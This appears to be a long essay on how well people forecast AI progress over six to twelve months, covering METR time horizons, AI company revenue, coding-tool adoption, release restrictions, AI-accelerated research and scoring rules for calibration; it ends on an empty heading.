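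Their main mistake was to forecast a rate between the old trend and the faster one since 2024. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the two. Cotra's 24 hours and Greenblatt's 170 days were similar compromises. Anyone who simply extended the recent trend did better. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, which matches METR's figure in November.

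If forecasters were generally too cautious, they would also have underestimated progress where the faster trend had no bearing, and the evidence there is mixed. The superforecasters and the public, who were outside this small circle, underestimated progress even more, which supports the idea of a general bias. But forecasts for SWE-bench Verified in 2025 were too high, and Cotra's March guess probably was too. Naam argues that forecasts of real work inside AI companies are far too high. On 1 September, an extrapolation from benchmark scores gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its own work. METR's results suggest a much shorter horizon of 7 to 10 hours, but even that is at least 35 times OpenAI's estimate.

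One shared surprise therefore explains the missed coding forecasts better than general caution does. The speed of AI research may have been a second surprise. *METR Time Horizons* correctly forecast how fast horizons would grow, but its author expected AI to double the pace of research only in early 2028, with horizons of about six months. METR's estimate for Anthropic came more than a year earlier, when horizons were about a week. If that estimate is right, even a perfect forecast of time horizons would not have predicted the acceleration in research.

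AI Digest's 2026 survey, which Epoch AI invited its readers to take, should soon provide better evidence. If its questions run to 31 December, as the 2025 questions did, the results will include forecasts that were too high as well as those that have already proved too low.

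## How predictable are revenue, adoption and the availability of tools?

Revenue and use have been harder to forecast than benchmark scores. Forecasts of revenue in 2025 were far too low, but extending the spring 2026 trend would have greatly overestimated revenue by that autumn. A forecast of what people can buy also has to allow for governments or developers keeping finished models off the market.

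### Half the true figure

The median respondent to AI Digest's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, which Epoch AI found the most striking result of the survey.

Part of the error came from the survey's baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. The rest came from underestimating growth. Many respondents who explained their forecasts expected revenue to grow two- or threefold in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Epoch AI attributes more of the error to the growth forecasts than to the baseline, because even a threefold rise from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

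The median forecast itself suggests a more even split. It was 3.4 times the baseline in the survey, which is faster growth than most of the written explanations mention:

- Error from the baseline: 6.4/4.7 = 1.36
- Error from growth: 4.75/3.40 = 1.40
- Total: 1.36 × 1.40 = 1.90, which equals 30.4/16

If respondents did start from $4.7 billion, the two errors were about the same size, and they could have avoided the first by checking the date of the figure. Some may also have forecast the full year's revenue instead of the annualised rate at year-end. Epoch AI doubts that this explains much, since nine of the 33 written explanations clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year.

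Superforecasters underestimated 2026 revenue as well. According to Todd, they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

### Two ways to count the same sale

A company's annualised revenue, or run rate, depends on how it is calculated. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) describes the method in Anthropic's stock-market filing. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees. This gave about $81 billion on 31 October. Revenue for the quarter that ended a month earlier was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion a year. If a question about "Anthropic's annualised revenue" doesn't specify which method to use, the answers could differ by almost 20%.

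The discrepancy was bigger for OpenAI. In September, news outlets widely reported that its annualised revenue was $70 billion, but in October *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. The figures differ because they use different accounting methods, not because OpenAI missed a projection. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, for investors who wanted to compare the two companies.

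The comparison depends heavily on the method. Ehsan calculates that Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion on 30 September. That is 42% more than OpenAI's $50 billion, but about the same as OpenAI's restated figure of $70 billion.

### The slowdown of late 2026

Anthropic's revenue rose about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and about 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The third quarter's $17 billion was still more than 12 times the figure for a year earlier. The table shows the third-quarter forecasts that different growth rates would have given, starting from the second quarter's $11.6 billion.

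| Assumed growth | Third-quarter revenue |
|---|---|
| 144% again | $28.2 billion |
| Tenfold a year | $20.5 billion |
| Sevenfold a year | $18.8 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $17.3 billion |
| Actual result | $17.0 billion |

The tenfold rate is Anthropic's longer-term trend. The fivefold to sevenfold range is the AI Futures Project's estimate from August, and its lower end was almost exactly right. The group made that estimate halfway through the quarter, but the result still gives some support for expecting very fast growth to slow.

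Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. According to Anthropic's filing, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52%.

Customers' spending probably mattered more. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that usage fees made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and that much of its revenue isn't covered by long-term commitments. About 250 customers had each brought in at least $10 million over the previous year. If customers like these run fewer agents, revenue falls within weeks. *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (SaaStr, 2026) cites Ramp's data on transactions at more than 85,000 US businesses, which show that spending by the heaviest AI spenders peaked in July. Computing power can also limit sales, since Anthropic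 has at times wanted more than cloud providers would supply.

On 15 October, *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) estimated from quarterly totals that Anthropic had barely grown between July and September. The estimate was reasonable, but the company's run rate rose by about $10 billion, or 14%, in October. The run rate is a 28-day measure, so one strong month can change it a lot, and Anthropic warns that its growth will slow, possibly sharply. Revising a twelve-month forecast after either piece of news would have meant relying on very few weeks of data.

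OpenAI missed a revenue target that autumn. Its run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays the report, which attributes the result partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. OpenAI knows more than outsiders do about its orders, prices and release dates, so an outsider's forecast of its revenue should allow for an error of at least 20%.

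GPT-6.2 also shows how loosely revenue follows measured capability. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but one early tester quoted by Forlini "genuinely hated" parts of it and did not recommend it for coding over the older Claude Opus 5.5.

### Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

Forecasting the market for coding tools requires figures for individual products. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that Claude Code had passed $500 million in annualised revenue. The later figures in the table come from DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026).

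| Date | Claude Code's annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over $0.5 billion |
| February 2026 | Over $2.5 billion |
| End of March | Over $6 billion |
| End of April | Over $10 billion |
| June | Over $14 billion |
| 6 July | $14.3 billion |
| 10 August | $15.1 billion |

From September to February, revenue doubled about every 2.2 months. Extending that rate from February would have predicted about $17 billion for early August, 14% above the estimate for that date. The forecast would have been close by luck, because growth first sped up and then nearly stopped. Between February and June, revenue doubled about every 1.6 months, and extending that rate from June would have predicted about $33 billion for early August, more than twice the estimate.

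The last two figures are estimates by TickerTrends, an outside data tracker, so the change of source could account for some of the sudden stop in growth. But TickerTrends' figures rose only 6% in five weeks, and growth in Anthropic's total revenue also slowed. DoNews suggests that Claude Code had already won over programmers, who were the easiest customers to convert because they have clear tasks and tests that show whether an agent has finished the job.

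虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue run rate at about $65 billion at the end of July. Claude Code made up a little over a fifth of that. Coding's share of Anthropic's revenue is larger, since the company also sells its models to the makers of other coding tools, such as Cursor. Cursor announced in November 2025 that it had passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, but adding its revenue to Anthropic's would count some of the same money twice.

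The available figures for Codex are user counts. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users on 2 June, over six times as many as in February. The count reached 8 million in mid-July and 20 million in late August. An AI-generated summary of 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026) puts it above 40 million by October, but that number needs a better source before anyone uses it as a baseline.

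These numbers don't all count the same thing. 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* explains that on 9 July OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app and introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. From then on, the reported totals combined Codex with ChatGPT Work. Even in June, about 20% of Codex users were knowledge workers outside software development, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. The rise from 5 million to 40 million is therefore poor evidence of how many more programmers adopted the tool, and a forecaster who predicted developer numbers perfectly in June could still have been wrong about the reported total.

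User growth also predicted revenue poorly. The combined number of users roughly doubled between late August and October, but OpenAI's revenue run rate stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November. New users may be on free or cheap plans, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many become large business customers.

### Which company will lead?

Some changes of leader are foreseeable. In December 2025, Dario Amodei forecast that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year in "maybe even the most likely world" (Fortune, 2026). This happened in about six months, with Anthropic's revenue reaching $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI's $6.7 billion. The accounting difference probably doesn't change which company led, because raising OpenAI's figure by the same proportion as in September gives only $9.4 billion. Amodei knew his own company's orders,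 but an outsider could have made a similar forecast from public trends. OpenAI's annualised revenue had less than quadrupled in 2025, growing much more slowly than Anthropic's.

The lead in capability is much harder to predict because the companies are so close. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, with a record score of 174 on the Epoch index, and Epoch AI reported the rough tie eight days later. A forecast of a best score of about 174 for mid-November would have been right on both dates, but a forecast that Anthropic would be ahead would have been clearly right only on the first.

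The best score is easier to predict than which company will achieve it. Suppose a forecaster expects company A's best model to score 182 next June and company B's to score 180, with independent errors that each have a standard deviation of 4 points. The higher of the two scores then has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, or roughly three months of progress at the index's usual rate, because one company can make up for the other's disappointing model. But A has only a 64% chance of leading. Adding a third or fourth strong company makes the best score even easier to predict, but makes it harder to predict which company will lead.

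New competitors also make the leader harder to predict. Forlini reports that Google's Neon model, released in late November, was already gaining market share, and that Amazon's first open model, Ergo, was well received in its first few days. A forecast of the leader should give "other" a non-negligible probability, include a rule for ties, and name the measure used to decide who leads. In November 2026, Anthropic led in revenue and was roughly tied with OpenAI on the Epoch index, but Codex had gained ground faster than Claude Code over the summer.

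### Models that exist but are not for sale

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Customers could not buy the models in between, although they were as capable as before. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the Commerce Department's order as part of a de facto licensing system, even though an executive order issued the same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

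OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The full launch followed on 9 July, and Codex passed 8 million weekly users within days. Forecasting Codex's growth that summer therefore partly meant predicting when officials would be satisfied. Outsiders have little to base such a prediction on. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to disclose information about its framework for testing models before release.

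Companies also hold models back by choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause has no fixed end date. Anthropic also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The training delay postpones the next model's capabilities, while the release pause could leave Anthropic with a much better coding model in early 2027 that ordinary customers can't use.

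A tool's context window and usage limits can change while it is on sale. Within 48 hours of the GPT-5.6 launch, OpenAI's traffic was about twice its previous peak. Over the next few days, OpenAI reduced the model's context window from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 because the larger limit had caused unexpected charges. Anthropic responded to Codex's growth by raising Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50%. Developers with long tasks may notice such changes more than a difference of a few points on a benchmark.

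### Putting availability into the question

A forecast question should say which event counts: a company has a model internally, publishes its results, gives it to selected customers or puts it on general sale. Only general sale may matter to someone budgeting for next year, but a regulator concerned about what AI can do would want to know about the earlier events.

To forecast general sale, one could ask, "On 1 June 2027, will a company in the United States be able to buy, without special approval, a coding tool whose model has a published score of at least 60% on FrontierCode 2.0?" This wording would exclude a model that the government had withdrawn in May, or one limited to selected partners. If the forecaster wants to count models that were on sale earlier but no longer are, the question should say "at any time before 1 June". If a tool's limits or price matter to the buyer, the question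 should also set a maximum cost for a stated amount of work.

The forecaster can estimate the two parts separately and multiply them:

P(on sale) = P(model exists) × P(on sale, if it exists)

If there is an 80% chance that some company has such a model by the date, and an 85% chance that at least one is on general sale if so, the combined probability is 68%. The second probability should usually be lower for a more demanding threshold, because the most capable models are also the most likely to face restrictions. The US order affected Anthropic's most advanced models, and Anthropic's own pause applies to new frontier models. Competition raises the second probability, because a restriction on one company need not change the outcome if a rival has an equally good model on sale. That probability should therefore be higher for "any company" than for a named one, unless the most likely restriction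 is a government rule that covers them all.

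## Why do forecasts six to twelve months ahead go wrong?

Forecasts six to twelve months ahead can be too low or too high. Since 2024, new training methods, unreleased models and AI's help with AI research have tended to make them too low. Benchmark ceilings have made some forecasts of scores too high, while release dates and the effort spent on a test can cause errors in either direction. The largest errors come from a lasting change in the rate of progress or from differences in elicitation, meaning how well testers draw out a model's abilities. Differences in elicitation can matter more than a year's improvement in the models.

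### The frontier moves in steps

A trend line rises every day, but the best available score changes only when a company releases a better model. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 took the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index from GPT-6 Astra on 9 November 2026, so the correct forecast for that day was five points higher than for the day before.

The best score rises in steps, so a simple extrapolation is slightly too high on average. Forecasters usually draw the line through record-setting models at their release dates, but the best score then stays flat until the next record. If records come every three months, the best model is a month and a half old on average. At the usual 14 points a year, the line then overstates the best score on the Epoch index by about 1.8 points on average, and by twice that just before the next record. It overstates a time horizon that doubles every 131 days by about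 27%. Anthropic's six-week training delay could by itself push a release past a forecast's deadline. Forecasts of METR's published horizons face a further delay, because METR may measure a model long after its release, or never.

Forecasters can also expect too much after a large step. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examined the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later. It converted the rise in index score into 2.86 doublings of time horizon, which would take Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87. METR's tasks at the time were too short to check this. In November, METR used longer tasks and put models such as GPT-6 Astra, released after Mythos Preview, at about a working week. The 87-hour estimate was therefore probably about double the true figure.

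### When the rate itself changes

According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster that October. Forecasts that extended the old rates would have been too low, by about 7 points on the index after a year. For time horizons, 40% faster growth shortens a seven-month doubling time to five months, which raises a year's growth from 3.3-fold to 5.3-fold.

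The usual explanation for the faster growth is that companies found a second way to improve their models. They had relied mainly on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but in 2024 they began to use much more reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length and use tools. Epoch AI cautions that reinforcement learning grew, models began to write out their reasoning, and companies used more computing power to run each model, all within a few months. Forecasters can't separate the effects of these changes in the data, which makes it harder to predict when the faster growth will end.

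A lasting change in the trend is also hard to tell from one good release early on. If the index speeds up from 7 points a year to 14, the extra gain after six months is only 3.5 points, less than the step from GPT-6 Astra to Fable 5.2.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record that seems to show another break. It covers the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase that it had kept out of training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

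loss = −(average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The same quantity is also known as log-perplexity.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham for METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to data on pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. At the new rate, loss falls more in nine months than it would in four years at the old rate.

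The break may be a one-time catch-up. The pseudonymous gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud in those terms around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph. If gw is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Testing this would take several more models, and until then gw's explanation is at least as plausible as a permanent sevenfold speed-up.

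Loss also leaves out part of what makes a coding tool good. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's own loss curve and explains that loss helps to forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve problems. The Epoch index and a similar one called MCI show no matching break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for the gap, that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. OpenAI's record is a reason to raise the upper end of a forecast, but not to expect coding scores to improve seven times as fast.

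### Tests that end before the forecast does

A benchmark score near its ceiling rises more slowly than the models improve, so forecasts of the score tend to be too high. A 2025 forecast for SWE-bench Verified was about seven points too high. OpenAI stopped reporting the score two months after the forecast's deadline.

The same ceiling can lead people to underestimate ability. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate by August, so they no longer registered improvements in its models. Anthropic still didn't believe that AI was doubling the speed of its research, but it became less sure of this.

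Tests now change so often that a question about results twelve months ahead is likely to outlast the version of the test it names. METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, a new version in January 2026 and another that November, so each version lasted about ten months. Cognition replaced FrontierCode after about four months. A new version can also leave older models without comparable scores. For the January version, METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed major changes to the scaffold, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend.

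The direction of this error depends on the new test. METR's January tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, so a correct forecast for the old tasks would have looked much too low. FrontierCode 2.0 lowered most scores, so a correct forecast for the earlier version would have looked too high.

### The effort behind a score

Forecasts of the best published score tend to be too low when they are based on ordinary runs, because someone will usually have spent more on the scaffold or on computing. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, the best public scaffold scored 1.2 log-odds units higher than Pimpale and colleagues' simple one. That is more than twice the 0.5 units that the best published score gained in all of 2025, counted from o3's result.

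The error reverses in forecasts for ordinary users, such as a firm that runs each agent once at the default setting. If these forecasts are based on past scores from elaborate scaffolds and many attempts, they will be too high.

Fixing a budget in advance removes only part of the problem. If METR's explanation of the loss data is right, some models gain more than others from writing extra tokens. A budget that was generous for 2025 models could then hold back 2026 models, and a test that kept it fixed would understate progress. A forecaster could still predict the score under that budget, but the score would no longer measure the best the models can do.

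### What companies keep to themselves

Outsiders base their forecasts on released models and published figures, which lag behind what the companies know. They therefore underestimate the companies' internal capability, and sometimes the next public release too.

Adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised its estimated pace from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz explains that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, but the internal models made that explanation harder to defend. An unreleased model isn't necessarily far ahead, though. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found two internal models that differed by only 1.6 to 1.7 points from public models with the same dates, which is about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year.

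Withheld figures may have mattered more. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, though a factor above two was also plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but it would also have fitted a speedup of 1.2.

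METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outsiders had been working from much weaker evidence. In May Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. In July METR (2026) had little to cite beyond staff estimates, which it treated with caution, and a survey in which 4 of 18 respondents at Anthropic thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months' work on its scaffold. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Some evidence was public, though,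 as Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5 times in its September documentation for Opus 5.5.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If better coding agents help researchers build the next agents sooner, progress speeds up, and a forecast that assumes a constant rate will be too low. The best evidence comes from METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. The team reviewed data on models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

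METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The 95% interval in the table comes from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Way of estimating the pace | Multiple of the earlier rate |
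|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay's fit, with a separate jump at Mythos | 1.63 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores may be inflated.

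METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. The doubling has some public support, but the 80% figure rests mainly on METR's judgement.

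A twofold speedup of progress would require a much larger speedup of researchers' work. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, explains why. Capability grows through better algorithms and through more training compute. If each normally supplies half of the growth and compute keeps its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally:

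speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Without extra compute, a two- to threefold speedup then requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12x, which is consistent with that estimate. But developers have misjudged their own speed before, and a different weight for experiments would change the estimate a lot. Anthropic also reported an eightfold rise in the code each engineer merged per day, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

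In response to METR's assessment, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) offers a different explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later. This explains the start of the acceleration well, and METR also gives other factors a larger role in that period. It explains METR's view of the current pace less well, but METR's reasons for that view are redacted.

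Even if AI is the main cause, the speedup may not keep growing. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces better models. METR's assessment is strong evidence for the first stage. For the second, it is evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps without extra compute, but it doesn't settle whether a shortage of compute would limit the speedup to several times today's pace. METR saw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones.

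The consequences depend heavily on how far ahead the forecast is. The table uses Anthropic's recent rate of 29 points a year on AECI and an earlier rate of 29/1.9, or about 15 points a year. The last row assumes, for illustration, that the pace doubles again over the year.

| Assumed pace | Gain in six months | Gain in twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier rate | 8 points | 15 points |
| Recent rate, steady | 15 points | 29 points |
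| Recent rate, doubling over the year | 17 points | 42 points |

Knowing the current pace matters far more than knowing whether it is still rising when the forecast covers six months, but by twelve months both matter about equally. The first two rows could also apply if nostalgebraist is right, because a delayed gain from reinforcement learning can last for years without compounding.

### The slowdown expected in 2026

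Early in 2026 several writers argued that the fast growth since 2024 would soon slow. They reasoned that companies had started with little reinforcement learning, so they could increase it much faster than their total computing power, but only for a time. Suppose total training compute grows fourfold each year, while reinforcement learning starts at 2% of it and grows tenfold each year. Its share then rises each year, to 5%, 12.5%, 31% and 78%. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the total. On this argument, the doubling time for time horizons would lengthen from about three and a half months to the earlier seven months by the end of 2026 or during 2027. Even so, after two years of the faster growth, horizons would be about ten times as long as under the old trend.

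Progress did not immediately return to the old rate. Doubling every seven months from Opus 4.5's five hours in November 2025 would give about 16 hours a year later, far less than a working week. Kinniment and colleagues' November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time also showed no slowdown. The record on the Epoch index rose 20 points between January and early November, compared with about 11.5 at the usual rate.

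A gradual slowdown is harder to rule out. If the doubling time had lengthened steadily over the year, halving the growth rate by November, horizons would have reached about 30 hours, compared with about 54 without any slowdown. A 40-hour week is almost exactly halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, and METR changed its tasks in the meantime. METR's 3.6-month doubling time favours continued fast growth, but an average over recent models might not show a change in the last few.

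The argument may have been right only about reinforcement learning. One of its assumptions was that pretraining would keep improving at its old pace, but OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in February. Another was that AI would contribute only a little to research in 2026. If gw is right, the gain from pretraining will fade once OpenAI has caught up, and a slowdown could still arrive in 2027. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal time horizon has grown slowly since June, which would fit an earlier start to the slowdown.

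Data on how companies divide their training compute would help, but METR saw such figures at Anthropic under terms that let the company redact them, so outsiders will have to rely on results from new models. Starting from a time horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives about 72 hours by May 2027, and a 3.6-month doubling time gives about 127. These forecasts differ by less than a factor of two, while the upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was more than 12 times the lower end, so it will take several releases to show which doubling time is right.

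## How should a forecast six to twelve months ahead be calibrated?

A forecaster is well calibrated if outcomes fall inside their 80% intervals about 80% of the time and events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. For METR's time horizon six months ahead, a calibrated 80% interval probably has to run from about half the median to about twice the median. The twelve-month interval should be somewhat wider. METR's current tasks don't measure the starting value precisely enough to justify narrower intervals.

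A good forecast is both calibrated and sharp. A sharp forecast has narrow intervals, or probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Without sharpness, 80% intervals can be perfectly calibrated but useless. For example, someone could answer eight questions in ten with an interval from one second to a million years, and the other two with an interval that nothing could fall into.

### Three scoring rules

For a yes-or-no question, the simplest common rule is the Brier score:

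Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that some model will pass 70% on FrontierCode 2.0 by June scores 0.04 if one does and 0.64 if none does. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest only when p equals q. With a belief of 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 90% gives 0.25. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. The absolute difference between p and o isn't proper, though it looks just as reasonable. With the same 70% belief, stating 70% gives an expected difference of 0.42 and stating 100% gives 0.30, so forecasters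 would have an incentive to claim certainty.

The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

The best possible score is 0, and worse forecasts score lower. The 80% forecast scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. This rule is proper too. For example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% has an expected score of −0.61 if they report 70% and −0.76 if they report 90%. The rule differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalizes confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives 99% to something that doesn't happen scores −4.61, and one who gives it 100% scores minus infinity.

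Forecasts of a number need a third rule, the quantile score. Suppose a forecaster states x as a percentile at level a (0.9 for the 90th percentile) and the outcome is y:

- If y is above x, the score is a × (y − x).
- If y is below x, the score is (1 − a) × (x − y).

A lower score is better. A 90th percentile forecast of 100 hours scores 0.9 × 20 = 18 if the outcome is 120 hours, but only 0.1 × 20 = 2 if the outcome is 80. Each hour too low therefore adds nine times as much to the score as each hour too high. The best forecast is the number that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding, because the expected increase in the score from going slightly higher, if the outcome is below that number, equals the expected reduction if the outcome is above it.

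Adding the quantile scores for the two ends of an 80% interval and multiplying by ten gives a convenient rule:

interval score = width + 10 × distance by which the outcome misses the interval

The best SWE-bench Verified result in August 2025 was 74.5%. A forecast interval from 74% to 86% contains that result, so it scores only its width, 12. An interval from 76% to 86% is narrower but misses by 1.5 points, so it scores 10 for its width plus a penalty of 15, or 25 in total. An interval from 60% to 95% contains the result but scores worse, at 35, because it is so wide.

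Proper scores can also compare methods, as long as the scoring data weren't used for fitting. Nguyen and Fithian compared ways of fitting the curves that relate an agent's success to task length. METR's standard method gives each agent its own slope. A simpler version, in which all agents share one slope, predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures, including Brier and logarithmic scores. METR had also tried a separate flexible curve for each agent, which did no better than the shared straight line. Extra flexibility tends to improve the fit to old data whether or not it improves prediction, so only held-out data can show whether it helps.

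### How little a short record proves

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 80% intervals for thirty unrelated questions should expect 24 of them to contain the outcome, but anything from 20 to 28 would be unremarkable. A forecaster whose intervals contain the outcome only 65% of the time would still get 20 or more hits about half the time. Thirty questions are therefore enough to detect severe overconfidence, but too few to reliably detect ordinary overconfidence like this.

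Questions about AI are also far from unrelated. One strong model can raise the best score on a dozen benchmarks in the same week. If every pair of questions has a correlation of r, then n questions carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.3, 30 questions are equivalent to only 3.1 independent ones, and the standard error of the hit rate rises from 7 percentage points to 23. Adding questions barely helps, since even a thousand would be equivalent to no more than 3.3. The 0.3 figure is only an illustration, as nobody has a good estimate for AI questions. The true figure for a single year could easily be higher, because most forecasts for 2026 depended on whether the faster growth since 2024 would last. One bad miss, such as the Metaculus group's interval for SWE-bench Verified, or one excellent year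 is therefore weak evidence of how well calibrated a person is.

Two extrapolations from the same history can agree closely and both be wrong, so their agreement is a poor reason to narrow a forecast's interval. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares two ways of forecasting the cost of a technology. A generalised Moore's law extends the trend over time, and Wright's law extends it over cumulative production. When one forecast was too high, the other usually was too, and by a similar amount.

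A better record needs to include forecasts made at different times over several years, some of them on subjects unrelated to AI. To decide how wide an interval should be, forecasters can also use evidence from older technologies, for which there are decades of outcomes to compare with what people expected.

### Why errors grow with time

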